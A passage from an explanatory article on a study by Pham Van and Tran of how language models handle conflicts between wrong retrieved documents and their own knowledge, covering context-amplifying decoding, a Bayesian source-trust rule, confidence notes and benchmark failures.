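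For 267 questions, the model had learned the correct answer but the context was wrong. These are the cases where a user most needs the model not to follow the document.

| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |

Pham Van and Tran conclude that amplifying the context turns refusals into wrong answers. Amplification may not explain the whole difference, for two reasons. First, the prompts differed. The prompt for plain reading told the model that neither source was automatically right and that it could report insufficient evidence, while CAD and AdaCAD used AdaCAD's own prompts. The paper doesn't test ordinary decoding with those prompts. Second, CAD amplifies the context more than AdaCAD does, because its α of 1 is always larger than AdaCAD's, yet it made fewer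 errors. The table shows that both methods are risky when the document is wrong, but not how much of the risk comes from amplification.

### A rule for trusting a source

When the document and the model give different answers, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the document is the one that is right:

odds = (how often documents are right in such conflicts / how often the model is) × (probability of the evidence if the document is right / its probability if the model is)

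The first fraction depends on where the documents come from, and the second on the individual case. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model repeats its own answer six times out of six, and that this is five times as likely when the model is right as when the document is. In a curated medical database, where the document is right in 90% of conflicts and the model in 8%, the odds are (90 / 8) / 5, or 2.25 to 1 in favour of the document. On the open web, where the figures might be 40% and 50%, the same six answers give odds of (40 / 50) / 5, or about 6 to 1 in favour of the model.

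The model may also do better by declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, an answer with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average, so answering is worthwhile only if q is above one half.

Pham Van and Tran built a system around these two rules. Before answering, the model takes the question and the context and writes short notes from its own knowledge, such as "Richard Dawkins, doctoral adviser, Tinbergen". It does this six times, and the system counts how many runs produce each note. A small network uses this count and other features to estimate how likely the note is to be true. The system then words the note as "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".

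Next, the model reads the context and the notes and reports separately what the context supports and what it knows itself. A classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The developers trained it on data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. A user who expects a different share π enters it, and the system adjusts every answer that comes from the context:

new odds = old odds × [ π / (1 − π) ] / [ 0.25 / 0.75 ]

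Suppose an answer from the context has a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user sets π to 0.75, the odds become nine times as high, which raises the probability to 86%, and the system can use the answer. If π is 0.1, the probability falls to 18%.

On the 267 questions with a wrong context and a known answer, this system answered 32.2% correctly and 16.5% incorrectly, and still declined to answer about half. When half of the contexts were right and the system had this information, it scored 4.4 points higher than the best existing method with Llama and 21.3 points higher with Qwen3.5-35B. The advantage disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100%.

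The notes contributed the most, and removing them lowered Llama's overall score by 14.4 points and Qwen's by 21.7. The system also warns the user when the sources disagree. When the context was wrong, plain reading gave Qwen's users a wrong answer without a warning 69.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the new system. But the new system raised a false alarm for 12.7% of the correct contexts. The extra steps take about 5 to 6 seconds per question.

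### Where the system fails

These results come from the kind of data that Pham Van and Tran used for development. Some of its wrong facts are also absurd, because the program that made them used George Washington as a default. He replaces the right answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, including one about the children of the musician Fela Kuti. But leaving those contexts out hardly changed the overall scores.

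The researchers then froze the system and tested it on ClashEval, the benchmark with altered drug doses and misspelt names. About 89% of the documents in this test were wrong. With Llama, the system beat AdaCAD by 21.3 points but still scored −29.1. A method that ignored the document scored −9.5, mostly by declining to answer. The classifier had been trained on short Wikidata facts and was far too confident about passages of text. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time, an error too large to fix by correcting the prior.

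An earlier version failed on questions about counting, comparing or combining facts. It treated anything mentioned in a note as a possible answer. For example, when asked for an author who had piloted steamboats, it answered "Mississippi River". Removing such candidates fixed most of the problem, but the classifier may need retraining whenever the questions change.

The system also can't help when the model has little useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time without documents. The system scored 2.0 at its default setting, compared with 11.4 for plain reading. Setting π to 0.99, which made the system nearly always favour the document, raised its score to 8.8.
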